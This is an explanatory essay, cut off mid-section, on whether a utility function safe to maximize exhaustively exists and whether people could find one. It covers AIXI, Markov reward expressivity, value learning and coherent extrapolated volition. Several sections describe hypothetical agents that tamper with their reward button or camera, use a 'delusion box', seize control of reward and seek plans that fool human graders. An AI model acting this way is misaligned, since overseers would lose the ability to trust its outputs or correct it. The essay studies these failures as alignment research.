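# Whether a utility function that is safe to maximize exhaustively exists, and whether people could find it

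## Utility functions, exhaustive search and AIXI

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to describe rational choice, in which an agent (a person, firm or machine) takes the option with the highest number. AI safety researchers use the same idea to think about very capable machines. If a machine could find and carry out whatever plan scores best, its effect on the world would depend on the scoring, and a small mistake in the scoring could matter a great deal.

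A utility function is safe to maximize when every plan that gets its highest score is acceptable to the people concerned. Whether such a function exists is a separate question from whether people could write it down, or specify it indirectly, with good reason to trust the result. People who write about AI have often argued about both questions at once.

### Plans and scores

A plan is a complete sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that an agent could carry out. An agent that cannot foresee what it will meet needs a rule, such as "take the ferry if it is running, otherwise walk", which counts as a single plan. Exhaustive maximization means scoring every possible plan and carrying out one with the highest score. Mathematicians write this operation as arg max, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats it as the simplest model of an agent that stands apart from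 the world it acts on.

Suppose a town wants a bridge over its river and gives the job to a machine that watches the river through a camera. The machine has four plans.

| Plan | Score for the bridge itself | Score for the camera picture |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Build a timber footbridge | 60 | 60 |
| Build a stone arch | 90 | 90 |
| Hang a screen in front of the camera and play film of a flawless bridge | 0 | 100 |

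If the score depends on the bridge itself, the stone arch scores highest, at 90, and the machine builds it. It would do so however small the margin, and it ignores anything about the arch that the score leaves out, such as cost or noise. If two plans tied at 90, exhaustive maximization would allow either, so a function counts as safe only when all its top-scoring plans are acceptable. When outcomes are uncertain, the machine averages their scores, weighted by probability. An arch with an even chance of collapsing into the river, for a score of 0, has an expected score of 45, which is lower than the footbridge's score.

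A machine that picks one of ten actions at each of a hundred steps has 10¹⁰⁰ fixed sequences to choose from, and even more plans if its actions can depend on what it observes. Exhaustive search covers all of them, including plans that no person would think of. Because the search ranks plans by score, a plan whose score is too high by mistake can beat better ones. Decision analysts call the resulting bias the optimizer's curse.

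### What the function scores

The function in the last column of the table expresses the same wish but scores the camera's picture. Film of a flawless bridge scores higher than any real bridge, so the machine puts a screen showing that film in front of the camera. Abram Demski discusses a similar case in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. A system that has learned from examples to recognize bridge-building has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building to its own camera. Its trainers can add examples with a television in front of the lens and label them as failures, but they cannot list every trick in advance, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the recognizer stays fixed.

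So it matters what the function takes as its input. It may score states of the world (a sound bridge crosses the river in ten years' time), the agent's observations, or whole histories, meaning the full record of what the agent did and observed, in order. A function over histories can score a bridge that the council approved differently from an identical bridge that the agent built without asking. A function may also score plans directly, as when an imagined judge reads and marks each plan.

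People usually care about the state of the world, so world states seem like the natural domain for a utility function. But an agent has no direct access to them, only a stream of data and a model of what produces it. The agent can therefore score a plan by its effect on the world only as well as its model predicts that effect.

### AIXI, step by step

The standard mathematical description of an agent that searches exhaustively is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It runs for *m* cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action, and its environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward.

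AIXI starts with no knowledge of how its environment works, so it considers every computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. It learns by eliminating the programs that fail to reproduce the observations and rewards so far. Each surviving program *q* has the weight 2 to the minus ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.

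The agent then works out the expected reward of each action. Suppose only two programs fit the record, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter has eight times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. An action that earns 1 if the shorter program is true, and nothing otherwise, has an expected reward of 8/9. Another action earns 10 if the longer program is true, and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is 10/9, so AIXI takes it. The full calculation does this for all programs at once and looks ahead to the end of the agent's life, assuming that the agent will choose the best action in each later cycle given what it has observed by then.

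Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts all of this on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards. The small numbers give the cycle: $k$ is the present one and $m$ the last.
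- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. $U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)$ is the output of program $q$ when the agent's actions are its input.
- The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs whose output is exactly the sequence of observations and rewards in question. The total measures how plausible that sequence is.
- The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end.
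- Each $\sum$ over $o$ and $r$ runs through everything the environment might return in that cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action for the cycle. They alternate because the agent gets one response before it has to choose again, much as a chess player does.
- $\arg\max$ returns the action that achieves the highest value, and AIXI performs it.

AIXI's entire purpose sits in the square bracket. Someone who wants the agent to pursue a different goal can take the rewards out and put in a utility function $u$ over complete histories:

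$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\,u(a_1o_1\ldots a_mo_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1\ldots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The beliefs and the search stay the same. Mennen (2012) proposed an agent of this type in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) worked out the mathematics for agents with no fixed end time in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

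If an agent's life never ends, there may be no highest score it can achieve. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once for a score of 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the step at which it presses. Pressing at step 2 scores 0.5, pressing at step 10 scores 0.9, and never pressing scores 0. Pressing one step later is always better, so no plan is best. To rule out such cases, they require *u* to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its score almost exactly. They prove that a best plan exists under this condition.

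### Why theorists use a machine that nobody can build

No computer can run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce their next output. At best, a computer could make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nothing would show when it had settled. Hutter therefore calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition" than an algorithm. Programmers have built rough approximations, one of which learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without anyone telling it the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses full AIXI as a theoretical ceiling, because it gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones.

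As an upper limit on capability, AIXI helps isolate questions about goals. When an ordinary system does harm, it may have lacked information, overlooked a better plan or run out of time. Those explanations mostly don't apply to AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and misses no plan, so its goal becomes the main thing to examine, though its starting weights over programs could also cause trouble. To check whether a real system would stay safe as it became more capable, Demski and Garrabrant similarly suggest asking what would happen if something actually maximized its function.

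Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and cannot be harmed inside it. A real machine, unlike AIXI, is part of the world it acts on, is smaller than that world, and is made of parts that it or somebody else could alter. A utility function that looked safe for AIXI to maximize might therefore be unsafe in a physical machine.

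### From a reward signal to a utility function

In the original AIXI, the reward comes from outside the agent, so someone has to send it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who, instead of describing what they want, press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. But AIXI maximizes the reward it receives, and it would get more reward by seizing the button than by pleasing the programmers. Researchers call this wireheading. Building the button into the agent as a sealed box does not help, even if the box punishes attempts to tamper with it, because a sufficiently capable agent still gains by taking control of the box. Wyeth and Hutter think AIXI would arguably seek power to its creators' detriment whatever rewards they chose to give.

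Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that highly capable agents built to maximize reward would often pursue goals that conflict with people's, because reward is not what people want from them. He proposed instead an agent that applies its own utility function to the futures it predicts, which he called an observation-utility maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant explain the change in terms of the box. The reward-maximizing agent predicts what number the box will put out and tries to make it large. Dewey's agent uses the box as it is now to evaluate each predicted future.

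Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Let the box award one point for each bridge, and let the agent choose between building three bridges and rewiring the box so that it puts out 1,000. The reward maximizer compares 3 with 1,000 and reaches for the wires. Dewey's agent asks how the present box rates each future. One future contains three bridges and the other contains none, so it compares 3 with 0 and builds. It has no need of guards or punishments, since tampering has simply stopped being attractive. This seems a real repair, at least for agents that choose by predicted reward as AIXI does. (Whether a neural network that people train with rewards ends up pursuing reward is a further question, which the definition of AIXI does not settle.)

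Dewey's "value learners" assign probabilities to many candidate utility functions and update those probabilities as evidence comes in. The designers don't need to know the function at the start, but they still have to specify what counts as evidence.

An agent that scores futures with its own utility function may still tamper with its observations if the function depends only on what the agent sees. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box" with which they could rewrite their own observations. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let *r*, which is less than 1, be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box has an expected average reward of at least *p*, because the box delivers the maximum reward of 1. Leaving it alone has an expected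 average reward of at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent therefore prefers the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 0.91 when *r* is 0.9, and exploration can bring *p* arbitrarily close to 1. Ring and Orseau made a related argument that an agent with no reward signal, only a goal defined by its observations, would also use the box.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) replied that the function should score the agent's model of the world instead. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, and he judged them happy because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would not have changed that belief. An agent that reasons this way gains nothing from a picture it knows to be false. Hibbard supported the proposal with two worked examples and did not claim a general proof. A drawback is that the designers must write the function before the agent learns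 its model, so they must describe bridges, people or health in terms they hope will match something in a model they have never seen.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski finds a flaw in using examples to give such a description. If people label certain scenes as bridge-building, then "whatever these people labelled as bridge-building" fits the labels at least as well as the meaning they intended, and no further labelled scene can rule it out. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent that learns from people directly would pick out the humans in its model. They also imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. An agent whose utility function rewards it for satisfying human preferences might hand out the drug, since those preferences are easy to satisfy.

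Dewey's agent would also protect a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. It uses its present function to judge any proposed change to that function, and most changes look like losses by that standard. Hibbard proved, under some common assumptions, that agents of this general kind will not choose to rewrite their utility functions. The designers may therefore have only one chance to put a safe function, if one exists, where AIXI's formula has *u*.

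## The claim that a safe function exists and the claim that people can find it

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks that functions safe to maximize may well exist, but that nobody will find one. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he grants that some ways of scoring plans would rank a plan people want at the top, and that some utility functions might be safe for AIXI to maximize. But he writes, "We are not going to find those globally safe Platonic functions." By "Platonic" he means that the functions exist as mathematical objects whether or not anyone has written them down. He thinks people should not even try to find them, because a designer who relies on such a function has to adequately score every plan the machine might come up with. He is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that can withstand the agent whose plans it grades, and about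 90% confident of this even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent.

This view is consistent, because a safe utility function could exist even if people could not find it. Similarly, a thief can be certain that one of the million codes on a padlock with six number wheels opens it, yet have no idea which one.

### The two claims stated exactly

Let $P$ be the set of all plans open to the agent and $A$ the set of plans that the people concerned would accept. Write $U(p)$ for the score that a utility function $U$ gives plan $p$, or for the plan's expected score if the function scores outcomes or histories. The top-scoring plans are those that no other plan beats:

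$$M(U)=\{\,p\in P : U(p)\ge U(q)\ \text{for every}\ q\in P\,\}$$

The existence claim is that at least one function $U$ satisfies

$$\varnothing\neq M(U)\subseteq A$$

In words, $U$ has at least one top-scoring plan, and all its top-scoring plans are acceptable. Without the first condition, a function with no top-scoring plan, like the one in the button example, would trivially count as safe.

The findability claim is that people can describe some $U$ that meets this condition and can have good reason to believe that it does, so a lucky guess would not count.

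If people can find a safe utility function, then one exists, but one could exist without people being able to find it. Decades of failed attempts to write a safe function would therefore be evidence that people can't find one, but almost no evidence that none exists.

### Proofs that cost almost nothing

The quickest way to prove the existence claim is to pick one harmless plan and build the function around it. Someone put this to Turner with a deliberately silly case: score 1 for sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 for every other plan in the universe. If $p^*$ is the chosen plan, the function is

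$$U(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p=p^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Mathematicians call this an indicator function. Its only top-scoring plan is $p^*$, so if $p^*$ is acceptable, $U$ is safe to maximize exhaustively.

Doing nothing can serve as the harmless plan. The function then gives inaction a constant score, say 1, and gives every other plan a lower score. The other scores must be lower because if every plan scored 1, even the worst plan would tie for the top score.

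Both proofs assume that an acceptable plan is available, though it may not be the obvious one. Doing nothing is unacceptable for a machine that is running a patient's ventilator. A fixed series of arm movements that is harmless in an empty room could injure a child in a crowded one, so $p^*$ may have to be a rule that takes account of what the machine sees. But the proof needs only one acceptable plan. As long as functions may score plans directly, the existence claim is true exactly when $A$ contains at least one plan. If $A$ contains a plan, that plan's indicator function is safe. Conversely, any safe function has a top-scoring plan, and that plan is in $A$.

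So the claim that a safe function exists carries very little information on its own. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* similarly observes that every program behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the program does what it would in fact do, and 0 to the rest. By this standard, a dishwasher perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 only to histories in which it washes exactly as it does.

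In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discusses how to define the behaviour people would want from an AI system, as opposed to how to compute it. He calls this the specification problem. The definition can be hopelessly impractical, requiring infinite computing power, or placing a person in an elaborate simulated world, with false memories of their life so far, to see what they do. In the comments, Shah considers the objection that people have no true utility function because their choices contradict one another. He answers that one could in theory rank every possible action sequence by preference, then construct a utility function that gives the top-ranked sequence the highest score. He says this function exists if an ordering over action sequences exists, "which seems very reasonable".

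For a finite list of plans, the function is easy to construct. Let $U(p)$ be the number of plans that rank no higher than $p$. If the town ranks the four bridge plans, from best to worst, as stone arch, footbridge, doing nothing and film, their scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the machine builds the arch.

The argument needs more premises than the indicator function does. One is that the ranking has no cycles. Suppose a council prefers an arch to a footbridge, a footbridge to a ferry, and a ferry to an arch. A utility function would have to satisfy $U(\text{arch})>U(\text{footbridge})>U(\text{ferry})>U(\text{arch})$, which is impossible. Another council might prefer both the arch and the ferry to the footbridge but be unable to compare the two with each other. Some utility functions that fit these preferences rank the arch highest, and others the ferry. With infinitely many plans, there may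 be no best one, as with the button.

Real preferences are often like this. In the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* a parent reports loving the children more than chocolate, yet being much more likely at any given moment to want a break from the children than from chocolate. The parent wants an AI to respect the stronger preference over the steadier one, but doesn't know how to make that a general rule. Another commenter had suggested earlier that no system could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so a consistent approximation might be a reasonable compromise. Such an approximation would give Shah his ranking, but somebody would have to decide which one to use.

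A reader of Shah's essay objected that ranking action sequences would involve many difficult judgement calls, and that calling one ranking the best assumes a standard for those calls that nobody can properly describe. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively, but maintained that some best way of making the calls exists in principle.

This disagreement matters less to the existence claim than it might seem. A safe function only needs to rank an acceptable plan highest, so people can disagree about how to order the rest. Shah's argument requires an undisputed best plan because it concerns a function whose maximum is the best thing the agent could do, which is a stricter requirement than safety.

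### When no safe function exists

Engineers rarely score whole plans. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the reward usually depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. Researchers call such a reward function Markov. If functions must take this form, whether a safe one exists becomes a real mathematical question.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who wants to convey a task to a learning agent. In one version, the task is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The designer looks for a reward function under which all the acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. Abel and colleagues proved that for some environments and some sets of policies, no such reward function exists.

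One of their cases has two states, two actions and a single bad policy. In an invented example with the same structure, a caretaker robot passes two fire doors every night and can lock each one or leave it open. People will accept any plan that leaves at least one door open.

| Plan | Acceptable? | Score if each open door earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both doors open | Yes | 2 |
| Lock only the first | Yes | 1 |
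| Lock only the second | Yes | 1 |
| Lock both | No | 0 |

Alice wants the three acceptable plans to tie: leaving both doors open, locking only the first, and locking only the second. But the reward can depend only on the door in front of the robot and what the robot does there. For the plans to tie, locking each door must therefore earn as much as leaving it open. Locking both doors then ties with the other three plans, so the robot might trap everyone inside.

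Alice's standard is stricter than safety, though. The only top-scoring plan under the function in the last column is to leave both doors open, which people accept. So the function is safe to maximize, even though it does not score all acceptable plans equally. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. The function meets this standard.

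Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows exactly which sets of policies can be the full set of best policies under some Markov reward. Each such set is defined by a list of permitted actions for each state, and contains every policy that takes only permitted actions. A reward of 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other makes these the best policies. Any acceptable policy with one definite action per state can therefore be the only best policy under some Markov reward.

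Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the unique best policy. The mixture's expected score is an average of the expected scores of the policies it mixes, so if the mixture has the highest score, "always play rock" must score just as high. If the even mixture is the only acceptable plan, then no Markov reward function is safe to maximize. Scoring whole histories would not help, because the mixture's expected score would still be an average. Only a function that scores plans directly can give 1 to the mixture and 0 to everything else.

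So the existence claim can be false if the functions must take a particular form. Loosening the form allows safe functions to exist again. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that if the reward can consist of several numbers, every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies (those without randomness) has a reward function that characterizes it.

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that take an environment and a set of acceptable policies and either return a suitable reward function or report that none exists. Their running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In a small, fully described world, these algorithms can therefore find the function, if one exists, once someone has specified the acceptable policies, but nobody can list those policies for the real world.

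### Plans that people could not have specified

Turner accepted the bubble-gum example. A function that merely whitelists a few plans has no grading rule that a plan could exploit, so the optimizer's curse doesn't apply to it. He guessed that the real difficulty is narrower, namely that nobody knows how to design an exhaustive maximizer that acts in the real world and picks a plan that does what people wanted but that they couldn't have specified themselves. His examples of such goals are modest, such as picking five flowers or making ten diamonds.

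A longer whitelist has the same problem. In a comment on Turner's essay, Shah considers an AI that chooses only from a safe subset of plans. He agrees that this could work in theory, but asks "what is this safe subset" and why anyone should expect the AI's plans to come from it.

Turner's two conditions suggest a stronger version of the existence claim. Let $W$ be the set of plans that do what people wanted, and $S$ the set of plans that people could have written out themselves. The non-trivial existence claim is that some function $U$ satisfies

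$$\varnothing\neq M(U)\subseteq (A\cap W)\setminus S$$

A safe function's top-scoring plans are all acceptable, do what people wanted, and are plans people could not have specified themselves. Chewing gum on a chair and doing nothing both fail this test because people could have written out either plan.

But the indicator trick also works here. If there is even one good plan that people can't specify, the function that scores it 1 and everything else 0 meets the condition. That function exists, although nobody could write it down, because that would mean writing down the plan. The non-trivial claim therefore amounts to saying that a capable machine could do something people want, by acceptable means, that they could not have spelled out for it. Anyone who denies this would have to think that people can already specify every good plan.

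In chess, people have found a non-trivial function that is safe to maximize, which also shows that one exists for a closed game. The function is short: 1 for a win, a half for a draw, 0 for a loss. People wrote it without knowing the moves, and programs that maximize it win with moves no human player would have found. It is safe largely because the rules limit the plans to legal moves. A machine that could choose among all real-world plans for winning a chess match would also consider ways to drug its opponent, and a score of 1 for winning would give it no reason to reject them. Turner's doubt concerns agents that choose among real-world plans, so the dispute with him is almost entirely about whether people can find a safe function.

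### Ten acceptable plans in a million

A small calculation shows how far apart existence and finding can be. Suppose an agent has a million possible plans, of which 10 are acceptable. Someone who knows nothing about which ones they are picks a strict ranking (one without ties) at random. Exhaustive maximization carries out the plan at the top, which is equally likely to be any of the million. The ranking is safe with probability

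$$\frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Safe rankings exist, and there are 10 × 999,999! of them, since any of the ten acceptable plans can come first and the other 999,999 can follow in any order. That number has millions of digits, but a ranking chosen at random still has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being safe.

To do better, a person needs information about $A$. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, so picking a safe ranking takes about 17 bits ($\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$). This is slightly less than the 20 or so bits needed to name one particular plan out of the million, because any of the ten will do.

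Common sense supplies some of this information. Suppose somebody can recognize 90% of the unacceptable plans and put them at the bottom. That leaves 99,999 bad plans ranked among the 10 good ones, and if their order is still random, the ranking has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being safe. This supplies just over 3 of the 17 bits. For an even chance, the person would have to recognize all but ten of the bad plans.

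The number of bits needed to specify a safe ranking grows slowly with the number of plans. With 10¹⁰⁰ plans, 10 of them acceptable, it takes about 329 bits, which would fit into 42 characters of ordinary computer text. So the amount of information need not be the obstacle, but people still need to find the right few hundred bits and have some way to tell that they are right.

### Four steps to a function that a machine can use

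To find and use a safe function, people have to describe a candidate, pick it out from the other candidates, know that it is safe, and get an agent to maximize it. The claim that people can find such a function covers only the first three steps.

AIXI's formula assumes that somebody has already described a candidate function. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) criticizes such planners for assuming a "utility oracle", a built-in function that can score any future. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes three difficulties in supplying one: people disagree about what the target should be, it is hard to learn what they want and what an action will lead to, and the target moves over time, partly because AI systems change what people value. He imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, which looks harmless until a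 new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction. People may therefore not know which plans belong to $A$ even when they agree about what matters. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt to describe the target indirectly, as what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues from information theory that nobody can completely specify harm if what counts as harm is settled outside the specification. This doesn't rule out a safe function, because such a function doesn't have to score every harmful plan correctly. Only the highest-scoring plans matter, and a whitelist is safe without containing any account of harm. Young's argument is a stronger objection in the non-trivial case, where the function has to recognize good plans that its designers never considered.

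Evidence about what people want usually fits many candidate utility functions. If people label a thousand of the million plans as acceptable or unacceptable, there are 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the rest, and all of them agree with the evidence so far. Behaviour is ambiguous too. A man who keeps losing at chess may want to lose, or he may be a bad player who wants to win. To tell these apart, as Shah explains, an AI needs a model of the mistakes people make, and the designers have to build assumptions about mistakes into it. If those assumptions are wrong, the AI may settle on the wrong function even though it matches everything people have done so far.

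It can be hard to know that a function is safe, even when checking it seems easy. To test a strict ranking of the million plans, an inspector has to look only at the plan in first place. But suppose the inspector wrongly passes one unacceptable plan in a thousand. Out of 100,000 random rankings, about one will be safe, and about 100 unsafe ones will pass inspection. A ranking that passes therefore has only about a 1% chance of being safe. Inspectors may also be less accurate than this when judging plans that people could not have devised.

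There are known limits to proving mathematically that a system is safe. By Rice's theorem of 1953, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to the alignment of AI systems that can run any computation. It adds, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that a system may be safe even though no proof of this exists within a given formal framework. Großmann also cites a recent result that finitely many observations from testing cannot, in general, certify such a property when the range of possible inputs is unlimited.

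These theorems rule out a method that works for all systems, but designers need only one system that they can vouch for. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that the general question is undecidable and note that people can still construct infinitely many AIs that are provably aligned. Großmann likewise grants that the worst-case results leave restricted cases open. This seems right, but a harder problem is that a proof can only establish a formal statement. It can show that a machine's plans will always satisfy a formula for $A$, but its value as a guarantee of safety rests on the assumption that the formula matches what people would accept, which is a question about people.

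AIXI maximizes whatever function is in its formula, so getting it to adopt a safe one takes no work. By contrast, training, as Großmann describes it, rewards a proxy for what people want, such as the output of a model of human preferences, and the proxy may be wrong. Even if the proxy is right, the system may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training, and may continue to pursue it competently in new situations. Shah warns that practical problems would remain even if the specification problem were solved. The system might act on its utility function before it has finished learning it, or face situations where what it learned no longer applies. It might also fail to find the plan the function ranks highest and carry out a worse one.

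## Idealized reflection as the judge of every plan

The main non-trivial candidate for a safe utility function scores each plan by what people would say about it after ideal reflection. A utility function for chess can be short because the rules define winning. The real world has no such rules, so this candidate relies on human judgement, which usually improves when people learn more and think for longer. Nobody has to write anything about bridges, health or fairness into the function, because the imagined judges would take them into account.

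### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known description of ideal reflection is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. Extrapolating a person's volition means using a detailed model of their mind to work out what they would want under better conditions.

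Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies idealized reflection to all of humanity. Yudkowsky describes it in one deliberately poetic sentence, in which each clause serves a separate purpose.

- *Knew more.* Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- *Thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. The clause covers thinking better as well as faster.
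- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred in him he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition does not include it.
- *Had grown up farther together.* People change one another's minds, so the extrapolation has to include their dealings with each other. It should not treat them as if each decided alone in a padded cell.
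- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* Some future wishes depend on choices that humanity has not made yet. In those cases the AI should keep the options open and wait.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* The AI acts on wishes that people strongly share.
- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* Fred's volition draws only on those of his desires that he would want it to draw on.
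- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict. Yudkowsky weighs them by strength and clarity rather than settling the conflict by majority vote, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could prevail over a weak, confused one held by 60%. A wish also counts for less if it is hard to predict, would be hard to explain to the person as they are now, or contradicts itself, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

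Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to press cheesecake on people now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

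Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules in the same paper. He now saw CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what people want to replace it with, and he worried that a built-in rule of compromise would be almost impossible to remove, since people would have to compromise on how to remove it. But without such rules, a majority might overrule everyone else. He imagined that 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or they might exclude the other 20% from the procedure. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility, but he refused to build in a bill of rights, because then the programmers would be choosing for humanity. He suggested a "Last Judge" as a possible safeguard, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

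### From one answer to a score for every plan

Yudkowsky describes CEV as asking humanity's volition one large question, roughly "what code do you want to run?", and acting on the answer, so it is not yet a utility function over plans. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a short summary on the forum that hosted much of this debate, the procedure would generate the AI's utility function. A more direct way to supply *u* in AIXI's formula is to ask the reflecting people about each plan or history separately and use their answer as its score. The function then never changes, although the imagined people can change their minds about anything, including how to judge.

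Turner thinks an AI that looks for plans a simulated CEV would rate highly has a reason to look for plans that fool the simulation. He does not have this objection to an AI that works out which program a wise and altruistic group of AI designers would recommend, runs that program and switches itself off. But he thinks such a scheme has almost no chance of working in time.

The argument that reflection yields a safe function has three premises:

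1. Reflection improves people's judgement of plans.
2. Enough reflection makes their judgement reliable on every plan.
3. What they would say about each plan is a definite mathematical fact, whether or not anyone can compute it.

If all three hold and at least one plan is acceptable, then the function $J$ that outputs these verdicts exists and is safe to maximize. Only its top-scoring plans matter, so the judges can be "reliable" even if they overrate a bad plan, as long as some acceptable plan scores higher.

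An indicator function is a much easier way to prove the existence claim. $J$ is attractive because it has a short description in words, could pick out plans nobody had thought of, and comes with a reason to trust it.

### Is the verdict a fact, and does reflection improve it?

The third premise holds up best. Yudkowsky treats extrapolation as approximating something that could in principle happen, such as giving a mind new knowledge, having it think for a year, or seeing what it believes after growing up for another fifty years. To make the result "a question of simple fact", as he wants, a designer has to specify whose minds to start from, what they learn and in what order, and how long they think. Chance also affects the result, since Yudkowsky expects different possible futures of the same Fred to write different AIs, but the designer can fix the random numbers in advance and set a time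 limit. A finite simulation then gives exactly one output for each plan, even if no computer could ever run it.

This makes the premise true but weak. A different syllabus or another set of random numbers also defines a function, and these functions may not all agree. A definite answer can also be a bad one. Yudkowsky's joke procedure, which replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves, has a definite output too.

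The first premise is true of much ordinary thinking. Yudkowsky also appeals to moral growth. He notes that racial segregation on American buses is within living memory, and that some practice that seems normal today may horrify people later. But reflection can also lead people astray. Wei Dai, another AI theorist, thinks that many strange religions and ideologies began with people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. His examples include Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose members killed themselves in 1997.

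It is also unclear who decides what counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky sees that it would be circular to define wisdom as whatever people would mean by it if they were wiser. He instead asks what they would mean by it if they knew more and thought faster, and then uses that answer in the next round. This avoids the circularity but does not guarantee that each round is better than the last.

### From better judgement to reliable judgement

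The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which moves from the claim that reflection improves judgement overall to the claim that it makes judgement reliable for every plan. Suppose the judges, after reflection, give full marks to only one bad plan in 10³⁰, an error rate far lower than any human institution's. If the agent has 10¹⁰⁰ plans to choose from, nearly all of them bad, about 10⁷⁰ bad plans still get full marks.

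Using several panels of judges would help enormously if their mistakes were independent. The probability that a bad plan would fool four such panels would be 1 in 10¹²⁰, and the expected number of bad plans that fool every panel would fall from 10⁷⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. But all the panels consist of human beings, who share many weaknesses. Similarly, an input designed to fool one neural network often fools others with a different design. Anyone who accepts the second premise therefore needs a reason to think that no plan could fool all the judges, and a low error rate does not provide one.

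### The judges who think for 5,000 years

In 2022 Turner and Garrett Baker described a function of this kind and argued that it was unsafe. The function is meant to get an AI to make diamonds. For each plan, a group of amplified humans (people with greatly enhanced abilities) spends 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds the plan would produce over the next century. The plan's score is the number they write down.

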